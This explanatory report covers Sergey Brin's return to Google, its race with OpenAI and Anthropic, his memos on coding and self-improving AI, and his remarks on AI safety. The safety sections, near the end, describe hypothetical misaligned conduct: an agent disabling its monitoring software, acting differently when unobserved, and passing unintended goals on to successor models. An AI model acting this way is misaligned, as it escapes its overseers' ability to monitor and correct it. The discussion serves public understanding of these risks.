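# Sergey Brin's View of the AI Race and of Google's Rivals

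## Brin's return to Google and his account of how it fell behind OpenAI

Sergey Brin, a computer scientist, founded Google with Larry Page in 1998. He stepped back from running the company in 2019 and later returned to work on artificial intelligence, which he regards as the greatest problem computer science has ever had. He thinks Google invented much of the technology and then let others take the lead with it, and that Google can and should be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the range of mental tasks.

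Brin said much of this in May 2025 at I/O, Google's developer conference, where Kantrowitz interviewed him alongside Demis Hassabis, who then led the company's AI laboratory. *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics* (Kantrowitz, 2025) quotes Brin at the top of the page: "anybody who's a computer scientist should not be retired right now." When Kantrowitz asked whether the race to build AGI had brought him back, Brin said it was the science, then added that "we fully intend that Gemini will be the very first AGI". The wording comes from a transcript by The Singju Post (2025).

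Gemini is the name of both Google's family of general AI models and the chatbot that runs on them. Google announced it in May 2023 as a model designed from the start to be multimodal, meaning it handles images and sound as well as text, according to 9to5Google's *Sergey Brin taking more active AI role at Google* (2023). Google formed Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops Gemini, that same year by merging its Google Brain team with DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014, as ChannelNews' *Co-Founder Sergey Brin Helps Google Get A Wriggle-On With AI* reported at the time.

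Brin and Hassabis did not mean the same thing by AGI when they spoke at I/O. Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025), which reported on the session, used the common definition, AI that matches or surpasses most human capabilities. Hassabis wants more than that. His AGI could do anything a human brain has done, including the work of Einstein and Mozart, and so consistently that a team of experts would need a couple of months to find an obvious flaw. Brin called AGI "kind of a spectrum" and acknowledged that several companies might reach roughly that range together, which makes it harder to say what being "the very first" would mean. In June 2026 he offered another test, AI that can improve itself, according to the summary of a public question session in CEOInterviews.AI's *Sergey Brin* (2026). A program that designed better versions of itself but failed at ordinary tasks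 could meet this test without meeting Hassabis's.

### Retirement and return

Brin was President of Alphabet, Google's parent company, from October 2015 to December 2019. He told an audience at Stanford University in December 2025 that he had planned to sit in cafés and study physics after stepping down. The pandemic closed the cafés within weeks. In Stanford eCorner's transcript, *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)* (2025), he describes himself as "stewing" and "spiraling", and losing his sharpness. When a few employees began going back to the office, he started going occasionally too, and gradually spent more of his time on what later became Gemini.

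Brin gave no year for these events. Fortune (2026) dates both the reopening of the offices and his return to them to 2023. That is probably too late for his first visits, since he remembers going in when the offices had been shut for only "a number of months", but it fits the point when the visits became a job.

OpenAI, then a much smaller company than Google, released ChatGPT in November 2022 and caught Google off guard after years in which Google had led AI research (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was ‘spiraling’ before returning to work*). Early in 2023, news came out that both Google founders were helping to plan the company's AI strategy. That July, the Wall Street Journal reported that Brin had been in the Mountain View offices three to four days a week in recent months, working with the researchers building Gemini.

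In the newspaper passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Sergey Brin Is Back in the Trenches at Google* (2023), Brin talks with the team about "loss curves", which plot how a model's errors shrink during training. He had also set up weekly discussions of new AI research and stepped into personnel matters, such as hiring researchers whom other companies also wanted. Business Insider's summary noted that the newspaper's account relied on "people familiar with the matter".

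Brin says a conversation with an OpenAI employee finally persuaded him to return to Google. At an All-In podcast event in Miami in May 2025, he said he had run into the employee, named Dan, at a small party, according to The Singju Post's transcript. Dan asked what he was doing with himself, given that this was the "greatest transformative moment in computer science ever". Brin, who was already going into the office a little, decided that Dan was right. He gave neither Dan's surname nor the date of the party, which may have been before or after ChatGPT's release. It is therefore unclear from the anecdote how much he was responding to ChatGPT and how much he feared, as a computer scientist, missing the best period in his field. He has consistently said it was the fear of missing out.

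Brin said in September 2024 that he was at Google "pretty much every day". In Miami he said that he had first followed pre-training closely, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data on large numbers of chips. He had more recently moved to post-training, the later tuning that has produced models able to reason through a problem before they answer. He runs "little baby experiments", partly so that he can say he did, and he says the code he has submitted would not win awards.

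It is harder to say how much difference this makes to Gemini. In June 2026 a host credited Brin with the model's revival, but he called that "a little bit exaggerated" and praised the team. Hassabis told Fortune that the founders' hands-on return had "been fantastic", both for pushing the technology and for getting the resources to train very large models. He may not be impartial, since the two founders together control the company's shareholder votes.

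### No executive title, a quarter of the votes

Brin holds no executive post at Google. According to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), he is an employee on a salary of $1 a year, a director since 1998 and a member of the board's Executive Committee. His power comes from his roughly 359 million Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, compared with one for ordinary Class A shares. They gave him 25.3% of all votes in April 2026. Page had 27.4%, so together they hold a majority.

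Brin's day-to-day influence seems to be informal. A person who knew of his efforts said that he used his "implicit power" as co-founder to steer resources towards the research he favours, according to *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026), a Reuters report on the change of leadership at Google DeepMind that August. Brin described himself similarly, as a "rabble rouser" who pushes the Gemini team and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the engineer who runs it, according to the summary of the June 2026 session.

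Brin's influence at Google has limits. In Miami he said he had found an internal web page listing the tools Google's programmers could not use for writing code, and Gemini was on it. He had "a big fight" with the people responsible, got nowhere, and took it to the manager he jokingly accepts as his boss, who backed him. Google dropped the rule, but only "after a shocking period of time". So Brin's remarks about what Google will do are not company policy, and they may take a while to become practice. They still matter, because he can reach any team at Google and no chief executive can comfortably ignore him.

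### The diagnosis: too little computing and too much fear

In the Stanford talk, Brin gave his fullest account of how Google lost its lead. Jonathan Levin, the university's president, asked how he saw the AI landscape, and Brin replied that in some ways "we for sure messed up". He dated the mistake to about eight years earlier, when Google researchers published the 2017 transformer paper. A transformer is a neural network that takes in all the words of a passage together and learns how much each word should count in interpreting the others. Because the calculation splits up well across many chips, developers could train far larger models than before. ChatGPT and Gemini are both based on this design.

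Brin said Google "didn't take it all that seriously" and did not invest enough in scaling up compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI models. This mattered because much of what a transformer can do appears only when a large one is trained. Google was also "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". "OpenAI ran with it", which Brin called a super smart insight, adding that some of those who had it were "our people like Ilya". Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* makes explicit that he meant Ilya Sutskever. Brin's chronology is a bit compressed, since Sutskever left Google to help found OpenAI in 2015, before the transformer existed, and so can't have gone there to exploit it.

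Fifteen months before the Stanford talk, Brin had attributed Google's delay entirely to fear. At the All-In Summit in September 2024, the host asked about a story that engineers had held back a code-writing feature until it stopped making mistakes, and that Brin had told them to ship it. Brin did not remember the details but wasn't surprised. He said Google had basically invented language models but "we were too timid to deploy them" (All-In Summit, *In conversation with Sergey Brin*, 2024). Benzinga's *Google Co-Founder Sergey Brin Admits Company Was 'Too Timid'* reported the same phrase that week. He also said the timidity was "for a lot of good reasons": the models made errors, said embarrassing things and were sometimes startlingly dumb, and a company as large as Google had more to lose. In the Stanford talk, he left out these reasons and added that Google had underinvested.

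Brin's account of Google's slow release matches what current and former employees told the Wall Street Journal in 2023, that Google had pioneered the technology but been slower than rivals to turn it into products. His claim that Google invested too little in compute rests more heavily on his own word, and minutes later he said that Google had been "big investors in compute for a long time". Both statements can be true if the company built plenty of data centres for search, video and cloud customers but gave too little of that capacity to training large language models. This is the most likely reading, but Brin gave no figures and did not identify a specific decision.

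He also did not say who made the mistake. The "we" has to include Brin, who was President of Alphabet for the first two and a half years after the paper came out. At Stanford, he admitted that he had supervised an earlier stage of the work loosely. Jeff Dean, the engineer who built up Google's neural network research, had been in his division, and when Dean reported that the networks could tell cats from dogs, Brin's reaction was more or less "oh, okay, cool".

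Both versions leave out a possible commercial motive for Google's caution. A chatbot that answers questions directly competes with the search results pages where Google sells advertising, which gave the company a reason to go slowly besides fear of embarrassment. When the host in 2024 brought up analysts who see chatbots as an existential threat to search, Brin replied that search was only one of the many things AI would touch. He may well be right that fear of dumb answers held the chatbots back, but he is unlikely to volunteer the commercial explanation.

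### What Google kept

Brin also saw reason for confidence, arguing that Google had kept up the slow technical work and so had the research, chips and data centres ready when it finally took the race seriously. The research on neural networks went back to Google Brain and the hiring of Dean. The work on chips went back about twelve years. Google started with graphics processors, on which most AI still runs, then tried reprogrammable chips, and then designed its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), now many generations on. Brin had said in Miami that Gemini runs mostly on TPUs, although Google also buys a great many chips from Nvidia. Amazon's data centres were the only ones he could think of that compared with Google's in scale. Very few companies, he said, have all of these.

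Brin admitted these mistakes at a favorable time for Google. It had released Gemini 3 a few weeks before, to enthusiastic reviews, and OpenAI had just declared a "code red" over the state of ChatGPT. The assets Brin listed had put Google back in the lead, but Cai reported that new models from OpenAI and Anthropic soon put it behind again. By August 2026, Google had delayed its next flagship model by two months because it trailed in areas such as coding.

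### The record behind these statements

Most of what the public knows of Brin's views comes from his stage appearances. Stanford published its own transcript, which makes it the best single document, though it misspells the first name of Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, as "Nome". For the I/O session, Google's *Highlights from the Dialogues stage at I/O 2025* (2025) confirms the event and the speakers, but the full text comes from an outside website. The Miami transcript credits Brin with a few lines that clearly belong to his hosts, and the 2024 summit transcript doesn't name the speakers. These transcripts are reliable for what he argued but less reliable for his exact words, unless a second outlet reports them too. Brin also talks loosely, often saying "whatever" and "I don't know", so a single adjective is weak evidence of what he thinks.

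Brin chose his words deliberately in leaked memos, such as the one on working hours from February 2025, but he was writing to motivate employees. The memos are therefore better evidence of what he asked of staff than of what he would defend in public.

Only unnamed sources describe what Brin does when nobody is recording, and their reports vary in reliability. Brin had confirmed the main point of The Wall Street Journal's 2023 story by March 2024, when Fortune published *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI* (2024), but *Google Co-Founder Sergey Brin Is Back at the Company* (Shibu, 2024) describes an appearance six months later as the first public confirmation. Cai spoke to seven people about Gemini's development, but the remark about implicit power comes from one of them, and Google declined to answer questions about Brin's recent involvement.

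## What Brin says it takes to win: people, algorithms, compute and faster release

On 26 February 2025, Brin sent a memo to the researchers who build Gemini. The New York Times first reported it, and The Verge's *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’* has the full text. Brin praised two years of work, then warned that "the final race to AGI is afoot". He thought Google had all the ingredients to win but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts. He then made nine short points, on subjects ranging from where people should sit to how they should test ideas.

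### Hours, offices and engineering habits

Brin wrote that, in his experience, "60 hours a week is the sweet spot of productivity". He thought people who worked much longer could burn out or lose creativity. He was harsher about a small number who "put in the bare minimum to get by" and demoralised everyone else. He recommended coming to the office at least every weekday, because people on the same project communicate better in person than by video. He also wanted fewer reporting lines that cross countries and buildings.

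Brin's requests did not change Google's official policy, which still asked for at least three days a week in the office, as Fortune (2025) noted, citing the Times. Some employees told The Verge that they found the request for 12-hour days ironic, since both founders had retired in 2019, just before the AI boom.

Brin gave no data for his figure of 60 hours. The economist John Pencavel, in *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2015), studied records of British munitions workers in the First World War. Up to about 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and people who worked 70 hours produced little more than those who worked 56. A 60-hour week falls in the range where extra time adds very little output. AI research is a different kind of work and much harder to measure, so the study can't determine the best hours for Gemini's staff, but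 there is no obvious reason why fatigue would harm research less than it harmed munitions work.

Most of the memo concerns engineering habits. Brin wanted the team to use a prompt (a written instruction) instead of training a separate model whenever a prompt was enough. He gave LoRA, which adapts a model with less compute by training a small add-on, as an example of needless complexity. He wanted fast tools, with nobody waiting 20 minutes to run a bit of code on Borg, the system that assigns jobs to Google's computers. He also asked for clear responsibility, with management and technical leaders working together.

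Brin advised teams to look for "real wins that scale" by trying many ideas in small experiments and expanding the ones whose advantage grows with model size. He argued that researchers who work only on very large models end up making minor tweaks, fitting the model too closely to its tests, or choosing whichever saved version happens to score best.

### Releasing sooner, and two products that came too soon

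The memo's last point is that Google "can't keep building nanny products". Brin complained that its products were overrun with filters and "punts", or chatbot replies that dodge the request, and he wanted Google to trust its users. This complaint was about what Gemini would answer. He didn't ask for shorter testing or earlier launches, and elsewhere in the memo he insisted that every test and dashboard should work properly. He argued for releasing sooner in his stage appearances, where he said Google's fear of embarrassing answers had let OpenAI get ahead.

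Too little testing had hurt Google a year before the memo. In February 2024, Gemini's image generator produced historically false pictures, including racially diverse Nazis, and Google paused it. Alphabet's shares lost $90 billion in value in the selloff that followed. "We definitely messed up on the image generation", Brin told an audience at AGI House, a gathering place for AI developers in San Francisco. He blamed this mostly on a lack of thorough testing and said people were upset for good reasons, according to *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024).

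Critics, mostly on the political right, blamed a "woke" bias in the model. If they were right, the episode supports Brin's complaint about nannying as well as the case for more testing. Brin said that Google didn't know why its model leaned left in many cases and hadn't intended it to, and that rival chatbots would also say odd things if people tested them deeply enough. He thought that within weeks of the failure Gemini was at least 80% better on the cases Google had checked.

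Brin's worst experience of an early launch was Google Glass, the computerised spectacles he introduced with a stunt involving skydivers and an airship. When asked at Stanford how young founders could avoid earlier mistakes, he said he had tried to sell Glass before it was cheap or polished enough, believing he was "the next Steve Jobs". In the Stanford eCorner transcript, he describes a treadmill on which outside expectations and expenses rise together until the team has to deliver by a certain date, whether or not the product is ready. He advised founders to develop their ideas for longer before launching.

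Brin thinks he launched Glass too early and Google launched its chatbot too late. Both views can be right if mistakes are harder to fix in hardware than in software. Google can change a chatbot within days, as it did after the image failure, but it can't easily fix a badly made pair of glasses once it has sold them. That is a reasonable argument for releasing software early, though it doesn't cover errors that do damage before anyone can fix them, as the image failure did when Google lost $90 billion.

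### First, but perhaps not alone

Three months after the memo, Brin made an unscheduled appearance beside Hassabis at I/O. He denied that the race had brought him back to Google, then said Gemini would be "the very first AGI". VentureBeat treated the remark as a quiet declaration of war in a field where most companies hedge about AGI.

Brin gave a longer, more modest answer in the same session. Kantrowitz asked whether one company would reach AGI and end the race, or whether Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and China might all get there. Brin supposed that one "company or country or entity" would be first, but he could imagine several more following. He said that when one laboratory makes an advance, others quickly match it, which he called "a constant leapfrog". He also thought that seeing a rival succeed inspires others to try, according to The Singju Post's transcript.

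This fits awkwardly with talk of a "final race". If rivals always catch up, arriving first brings some prestige and a few months of sales. It could bring far more if AGI arrives through the "takeoff" Brin described in the memo, in which AI improves itself. The leader's models would then help build their successors while everyone else was still copying the previous generation. How much the head start matters depends on whether AI improves itself faster than rivals can copy it. Brin didn't say, in the memo or on stage, how fast he expected that self-improvement to be.

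He has credited Chinese companies with taking part in this leapfrogging. In Miami he said that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had released "a really surprisingly powerful model" around January 2025, which "definitely closed the gap" with proprietary models. DeepSeek published its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone could download and run it. Google does the same with Gemma, a family of smaller models, but keeps Gemini closed. Brin told his hosts it was not yet clear which approach would win, according to The Singju Post. At Stanford that December he described the contest as one between the top American and top Chinese companies, moving so fast that anyone who skipped a month of AI news would be "way behind". He spoke as an engineer assessing competitors and did not present China as a danger on either occasion.

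### Algorithms as the main course, compute as dessert

A student at Stanford asked Brin what would come next once developers ran out of data and compute. He replied that better algorithms had already contributed more than either. People notice scaling because companies are visibly buying chips and building data centres, and because OpenAI and Anthropic published well-known papers on it. Brin said companies like Google would never turn down being at the frontier of compute, but he called that "the dessert" after the main course and vegetables of algorithmic work.

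His favourite evidence is the N-body problem, which he raised at I/O and at Stanford. The task is to simulate many objects, such as stars, that all pull on each other by gravity. The obvious method calculates the pull between every pair, which for a million stars means about 500 billion pairs at each step. A cleverer method treats a distant cluster as a single mass, which cuts the count to roughly 20 million. Brin remembered a graph he had seen as a graduate student, covering the 1950s to the 1990s, in which gains of this kind far outpaced the improvement in computers.

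Rough arithmetic only partly supports his example. Chips that double in power every two years improve about a million-fold in four decades, while the better method cuts the computation by a factor of 25,000 for a million stars. That saving grows with the number of stars, but it exceeds the hardware gain only in simulations of about 50 million or more. This leaves out other improvements in method, which would help Brin's case. The history of gravity simulations also can't establish what has driven progress in language models. Brin said that anyone who carefully lined up the past decade of AI would find algorithms ahead there too, but he gave no numbers.

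It can also be hard to say whether an advance comes from algorithms or compute. At I/O, Brin praised DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, which searched through possible moves before playing. He recalled that without that thinking time, the program would have needed about 5,000 times as much training to play equally well. The search is an algorithm, but it uses compute at every move. Today's reasoning models also do better when they work longer on a question, which takes more compute.

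Google's history is the strongest evidence against putting compute last. Google had the transformer first and still lost its lead. Brin partly blamed this on the failure to scale up, in the same Stanford talk in which he called compute dessert. Both statements can be true, because algorithms may well account for most of the progress in AI while compute determines which company is ahead. Google published the transformer, so every rival could use it, whereas a data centre is available only to those who own or rent it.

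In May 2025, Brin told the Miami audience that Google would probably always have top models it couldn't supply to everyone without limit from the first day. Users of the free version would have to wait a few months for the next generation.

### Why coding comes first

The first of the memo's nine points was "Code matters most". Brin's reason was that "AGI will happen with takeoff, when the AI improves itself". Li (2025), in *Sergey Brin says ‘final race to A.G.I. is afoot’*, noted this link between coding and self-improvement at the time, though most attention went to the memo's 60-hour work week. Brin has continued to hold this view.

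Brin's reasoning starts from the fact that AI research is largely writing software. Researchers write code to prepare data, train models and run experiments, so a model that codes well can take over part of the work of building its successor. Brin expected this to need "a lot of human help" at first. The successor should code better and take over more of the work, which speeds up development of the model after it. Once the models can continue this process largely by themselves, they have reached AGI in Brin's sense.

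For this to work at Google, the model has to be good at Google's own code, which was a specific request in the memo. A model trained on public software may write excellent programs but still use the company's private tools and libraries poorly. Brin also expects the benefits to spread beyond programming. In June 2026, back at AGI House, he said that training a model on coding can improve its mathematical reasoning and vice versa, according to the transcript *Where Frontier AI Is Headed* (2026). He called this "transfer" and said he hadn't predicted that specialised abilities would merge into general models as they have.

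At the same event, Brin defined AGI as the point where "the AI can actually improve itself". Other people define it as an AI that can do anything a person can, and he conceded that "probably those people are more correct". Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Sergey Brin Sees A Path To AGI But Not Beyond It* quotes the exchange, which also explains his priorities. The broader definition requires an AI to understand the physical world, and Brin agreed that this would make robotics and world models, which predict what will happen next in a scene, essential. But he admitted that his audience had probably spent more time than he had with Gemini Omni, Google's new world model, because he was "deep into self-improvement".

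The weak point in this argument is the step from faster coding to faster research. Someone still has to choose which ideas to test, and testing them takes chips. If models produce promising experiments faster than Google can run them, the shortage of compute will limit how fast research moves. Brin's advice to start small would reduce the compute needed, although some effects appear only in large models. He also acknowledged at Stanford that AI-written code sometimes contains significant mistakes and doesn't work.

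By spring 2026 Google was behind in coding, the skill Brin had put first. Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) described leaders worried that Anthropic was selling businesses better and more popular tools. Google was trying to unite some of its separate coding projects. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google DeepMind had formed a "strike team" to improve its coding models, partly because its own researchers thought Anthropic's tools were better. According to Capital Brief's summary of that report, *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models*, Brin and Kavukcuoglu were directly involved, and the effort included training models on Google's internal code. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, reported that the team was led by Sebastian Borgeaud, who had previously run pre-training.

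The Information also obtained a new memo in which Brin wrote that every Gemini engineer "must be forced to use internal agents" for complex tasks, as quoted in The Verge's *Sergey Brin said Google needs to catch up to Anthropic*. Agents are AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. In February 2025, Brin had urged staff to become the world's most efficient coders by using Google's AI. Fourteen months later he wanted to force Gemini engineers to use such tools, which suggests that many were not using them, or not for difficult work. At a town hall that same month, he urged hundreds of employees to move faster, a person familiar with his remarks told Cai.

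In June, Brin publicly acknowledged that Google had been late to focus on coding. He praised OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for deep coding tasks and recommended Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash for its speed.

### Why Google fell behind again

Google briefly took the lead with Gemini 3 in November 2025, nine months after the first memo. Four of Cai's sources blamed its later slide on structural problems it had never solved. Two of them said limited computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left too few resources for areas such as coding. All four said bureaucracy made Google slower to release models than its rivals. None blamed short working hours. The sources are anonymous and Google declined to comment, but their account is consistent with what Brin had said on stage about compute and his fight over coding tools.

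Brin anticipated some of this in his first memo, which contains his best-known advice. He asked for clear responsibility and shared leadership, and project leaders get into disputes when a team lacks them. But none of his nine points dealt with the supply of chips, a major cause of the trouble. That omission is understandable because he was writing to researchers, who don't set Google's budget. Google's cloud business competes with Google DeepMind for scarce TPUs. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told Wall Street analysts in July 2026 that the company would keep expanding its infrastructure to ease the shortage.

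Google was also losing people. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for predicting the shapes of proteins, announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic. Kahn (2026) counted him among several defectors whose departures had raised doubts about whether Google could stay at the forefront. The change of leadership at Google DeepMind followed in August, and Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced it in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

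Cai reported that in the months before the August changes, Pichai and other executives said Google was at the frontier in certain areas, such as video generation, and was committed to catching up in others. Coding was still one of its weak spots that August, eighteen months after Brin had put it at the top of his list.

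## What Brin has said about AI safety and extinction risk

Brin has publicly acknowledged AI's dangers. He wrote about them most fully in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT's release. Since returning to Google, he has mostly discussed them only when an interviewer raised the subject, and then in just a few sentences. No statement by him was found on extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all or nearly all people.

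### The 2017 founders' letter

In the *2017 Founders' Letter* to shareholders, published in April 2018, Brin, then President of Alphabet, called the revival of AI the most significant development in computing in his lifetime. He wrote that such powerful tools also bring new questions and responsibilities. He asked how AI would affect employment, how people can understand what it is doing "under the hood", whether it is fair, how it might manipulate people, and whether it is safe.

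Brin described the scope of AI safety in one sentence, writing that it ranged from "the fears of sci-fi style sentience" to nearer-term problems such as checking how well self-driving cars perform. He then introduced a list of Alphabet's safety projects and said he expected the company to lead in the technology and ethics of the field.

The letter came out during a public backlash against large technology companies, so Alphabet had reason to sound responsible. Bloomberg's *Alphabet's Brin Stresses Humility in Midst of Big Tech Backlash* (2018) found it sombre compared with the company's usual quirky letters. Brin mentioned the fear of AI sentience without saying he shared it. Sentience means the capacity to have experiences, which a machine could have without being dangerous, and Brin wrote nothing about extinction or about people losing control of AI. The Independent's *Google founder warns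 of AI’s ‘sci-fi style sentience’ potential* reported that he thought AI could lead to the doomsday scenarios of science fiction, although he did not write that.

Brin's list of uses included AutoML, Google's method for having machine learning design better neural networks. He presented it as an achievement, but it looks different today because it was an early and narrow case of AI improving AI.

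### Supervising AI, and being outdone by it

At Stanford in December 2025, Levin asked Brin where the technology was heading. Brin said nobody knew whether intelligence has a ceiling, and that human evolution had been slow compared with progress in AI. Levin then asked, "Do you think we're ready for the speed at which the technology is advancing?"

Brin replied that people were so far getting great use out of AI. He mentioned "doom and gloom forecasts here and there", but said that "everybody's pretty well empowered" and that the AIs were "periodically dumb enough that you're always like supervising them anyway", according to Stanford eCorner. As an example, he described asking about chip design on his phone and getting an overview that was 80% or 90% decent. He added that he didn't have all the answers.

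Levin had not mentioned extinction, and Brin did not say which forecasts he meant. He may have meant forecasts about jobs, which Levin asked about next, so Brin's answer is poor evidence that he dismisses extinction risk.

People check an AI's work because they expect mistakes. As mistakes become rarer, people check less, and the remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot. Brin was describing the present when he spoke about supervision, and a few minutes later he said that AI in five years would be very different from today's. He did not say what would replace this kind of supervision once the models stopped being dumb.

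In Miami seven months earlier, a host asked Brin whether he thought machine intelligence would exceed human capacity and make humans a stepping stone in evolution, as Larry Page reportedly described them years ago. Brin joked that "sometimes us nerdy guys go and have a little too much wine". He then said that he was already better off turning to AI for mathematics and coding, and that "it doesn't really bother me" because he uses it as a tool. If AIs became even more capable, he said, maybe "I'll look at it differently", according to The Singju Post's transcript.

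The host gave no source for Page's remark, and Brin neither confirmed nor disputed it. He explained how he feels about a machine that codes better than he does, but did not answer the host's question about whether machines might replace people altogether.

Brin moved straight on to a story about management. He had used an AI tool to read a work chat at Gemini and asked it who should be promoted. It picked a young engineer he hadn't noticed. Her manager agreed that she had been working very hard, and Brin thinks she was promoted. This is a good example of the supervision he described at Stanford, and it worked because the manager already knew her work well enough to judge the tool's choice.

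Brin returned to the theme of AI outdoing people at AGI House in June 2026. According to the summary published with *Where Frontier AI Is Headed*, he argued that people would continue to excel at things after AI surpassed them, as they have in chess and Go. That may reassure someone who worries about losing a sense of purpose, but it has little bearing on loss of control, since a chess program can't affect its opponent outside the game.

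### The world after AGI

Brin has said several times that he can't predict what AGI will bring. At I/O 2025 he said it was "very hard to foresee" what would happen once someone reached it. When Kantrowitz later asked what the web would look like in ten years, Brin replied, "I don't think we really know what the world looks like in 10 years", according to The Singju Post's transcript. Moments later he guessed that AGI would arrive before 2030.

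The AGI House exchange often cited for the same point, including in a Search Engine Journal headline, was about business. The questioner asked Brin for his "next big bet" for a society that already has AGI. Brin described the web, mobile phones and AI as successive waves of industry, and said that anyone who could name the next one would "have a fantastic company".

A less noticed answer from that session has more to do with safety. Asked how people could keep up with the models, Brin said that even at Google "we don't know exactly where the edges are" of what Gemini can do. He was talking about writing prompts, but safety testing has the same difficulty, because a developer can't guard against a dangerous ability it hasn't discovered.

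Brin expressed this uncertainty most carefully on a podcast made by X, Alphabet's laboratory for experimental projects. CEOInterviews' *The Moonshot Mindset with Adam Savage and Sergey Brin* (2026) dates the episode to 2 June 2026. He said people tend to plan around what a new model can do, for instance by rebuilding customer support, although the next year's model will do much more. He said one could imagine the world that any given level of AI would produce if progress stopped there, but that it was harder to work out what happens if progress continues. He called this "a very complicated treadmill to think through", as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Sergey Brin on artificial intelligence*.

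Interviewers have rarely pressed Brin on AI safety. Nobody at Stanford, in Miami or at I/O asked him directly whether AI might escape human control. At I/O, Kantrowitz asked Hassabis, rather than Brin, whether Google was trying to cause an "intelligence explosion".

### Product filters and loss of control

Brin's best-known complaint about caution is the line about "nanny products" in his February 2025 memo. He was writing only about product filters, not AI safety in general.

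Loss of control is a different problem. Researchers who study it worry that an AI will pursue goals its developers did not intend, and that the developers will no longer be able to correct it or switch it off. Filters do very little about this. A chatbot that refuses every rude joke might still disable its monitoring software when running as an agent, while one that answers anything might stop as soon as it is told to. To prevent loss of control, developers test how a model behaves when it seems to be unobserved, watch what its agents do, and limit which systems those agents can reach.

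The two subjects overlap when people misuse AI. A filter that stops a model from helping someone make a biological weapon protects the public, and removing it would be dangerous even if the model were perfectly obedient. Brin did not say in the memo which filters he wanted to remove, so there is no basis for assuming he meant this kind.

In the memo, Brin predicted that AI would come to improve itself, but he didn't mention loss of control. The omission is weak evidence of his views, because the memo was a short note on how engineers should work. He also said that fear had delayed Google's chatbots, but that fear was about products, not loss of control.

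### Why self-improving AI worries safety researchers

Brin's interest in recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI, bears more directly on loss of control. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, writing that a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task could also design better machines. He called the result an intelligence explosion.

One worry is that faster AI development will put pressure on safety testing. Suppose a laboratory needs twelve months to build a model, and each model lets it build the next in three-quarters of the time. The fifth model then takes less than four months. If safety testing always takes three months, it grows from a quarter of the schedule to about four-fifths, and a company in a race will be tempted to cut it. AI could speed up the testing too, but then people would be relying on AI to check AI.

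That leads to a second worry, that flaws could pass from one model to the next. A model that writes training code, produces training data and grades answers has a lot of influence over its successor. If it has developed an unintended goal, it could pass that goal on, and the people reviewing its work may not understand enough of that work to notice.

The unnamed source who told Cai in August 2026 about Brin's informal power over resources said recursive self-improvement was one area where he directs them. The article defined it as the point where the technology can improve without human intervention. Brin said at AGI House that he was deep into self-improvement, which confirms his interest but not the claim about resources.

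Brin said more in October, in a round-table discussion about Gemini 4 Argon, a new Google model. According to 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Business Insider's coverage, he said that Google was starting on the self-improvement loop and that researchers and models now worked together on the next version. This is much milder than the definition in Cai's article, because people still do part of the work. That August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) had made the same distinction for the whole industry, reporting that no company had achieved full self-improvement and that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing.

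The gap may be closing. According to 凤凰网, the company Gladstone AI interviewed researchers, many of them at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, for an October report, and most expected recursive self-improvement to begin within three to twelve months. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu, by then head of Google DeepMind, named self-improvement as a major factor in the faster launches, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

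Others at Google want this too. Efrati reports in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’* that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's record spending. Google would probably be pursuing it without Brin, though perhaps with fewer chips.

### The extinction statement and the calls to slow down

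In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Brin does not appear to have signed. He held no executive post at the time, and many people in the field who take the risk seriously did not sign either, so the missing signature is weak evidence of his opinion.

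Brin had another chance to speak about AI safety in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" in the race to build self-improving models. A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

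Amodei's plan included giving outside evaluators the same kind of access to AI companies that employees have, with desks, badges and laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to this. Associated Press' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026) reported that other technology leaders disliked the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

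No response from Brin to any of this was found. The closest is what he said in the Argon round table, which Google released about a month after Amodei's call. He said he was excited by the pace of Google's teams, and that the company would already be several models further on by the time people watched the video. He wasn't replying to Amodei, and may have recorded the video before the call, but he was welcoming the speed that Amodei wanted to reduce.

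### A defence of Brin's position, and the objections

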